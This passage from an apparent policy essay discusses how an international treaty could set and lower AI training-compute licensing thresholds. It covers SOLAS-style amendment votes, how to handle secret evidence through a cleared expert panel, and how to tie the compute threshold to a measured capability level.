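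Chip controls would put much less pressure on the United States, where Nvidia is based. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, but Taiwan is unlikely to withhold them from the United States because it depends on American support for its security. The other parties would do better to close their markets to models that American developers had trained without a licence using compute in the disputed range. This resembles the SOLAS rule on certificates and would cost the developers revenue, but it would not affect models used only in the United States or kept for a government.

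The leading states should probably have a say before adoption and no opt-out afterwards. Cuts within the agreed yearly limit would need an ordinary two-thirds vote, and larger cuts would also need the consent of both the United States and China. Each would know in advance how far the others could lower the threshold without its consent, and that its main rival could not opt out either. Both might still refuse this arrangement, since even a limited cut could be made without their consent. In that case, drafters could let a state delay a new figure for one year, as SOLAS does. With r = 3, the delay would leave that state's threshold three times too high for that year, a much smaller loss than a permanent exemption.

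### Secret evidence and what counts as technical

The technical body may not be able to show the parties why it wants a lower figure. For example, it may have tested an unreleased model, trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that can carry out serious cyberattacks. The developer will want to protect its methods, and if the model is foreign, a government may know about it only through spying. Publishing the details could also help other developers copy the method, which would make the old threshold outdated even sooner.

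The Chemical Weapons Convention makes little allowance for this problem. The Director-General must send the evaluation of a proposal to every party, and the Executive Council must explain its recommendation to all of them. The draft by Scher and colleagues protects secrets more. Officials of the technical body test the models, and the United States and China receive all the information the body has, but the other parties may receive only a summary of the results. In the worked case, the other 98 parties would have to decide whether to object based only on a summary, so their silence would be weak evidence that they agreed.

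A small panel of experts with security clearance could examine the full evidence and publish its conclusion without the details. Governments likely to object should be able to nominate some of the members, since a panel chosen only by supporters would not convince the others. Intelligence agencies might still withhold material from the panel, because they usually receive information from other agencies on condition that they not pass it on without permission. A cut to the threshold that relied on secret evidence could therefore expire after a year unless the technical body had confirmed it with evidence that every party could check.

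The technical body will often have open evidence, because it can test models that anyone can download. Ho, Denain and colleagues put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. With a scale like this, the technical body could find the least computation now needed to match the capability that a 10²⁶ model had when the treaty was signed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly proposes that the parties be able to adjust the threshold when a model reaches a set level of performance with less computation than before.

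This method would also help with the other likely dispute, which is whether lowering the threshold is a technical change. Experts can try to measure r, but the right threshold also depends on how much danger governments will tolerate, which experts cannot measure. If the treaty named a reference level of capability, the parties could update the corresponding compute threshold by tacit acceptance and require ratification to change the capability level itself. A government could still dispute the measurement, but it would have a harder time calling the update a political decision.

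The measurement would still involve judgement. Ho and colleagues found that their single scale predicted some results badly. For example, several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected on a coding test and worse on one involving images. A model could therefore match the reference level on average but be much more dangerous at one task. The technical body would also have to decide whose efficiency to measure. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the computation needed for a given capability can differ by up to 61 times between developers. Using average efficiency would let the most efficient developer train well beyond the reference level without a licence, while using the most efficient developer's would make others get licences for much weaker models. The second error is less serious if the rule only requires a licence, because the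 licensing office can approve those weaker models quickly.
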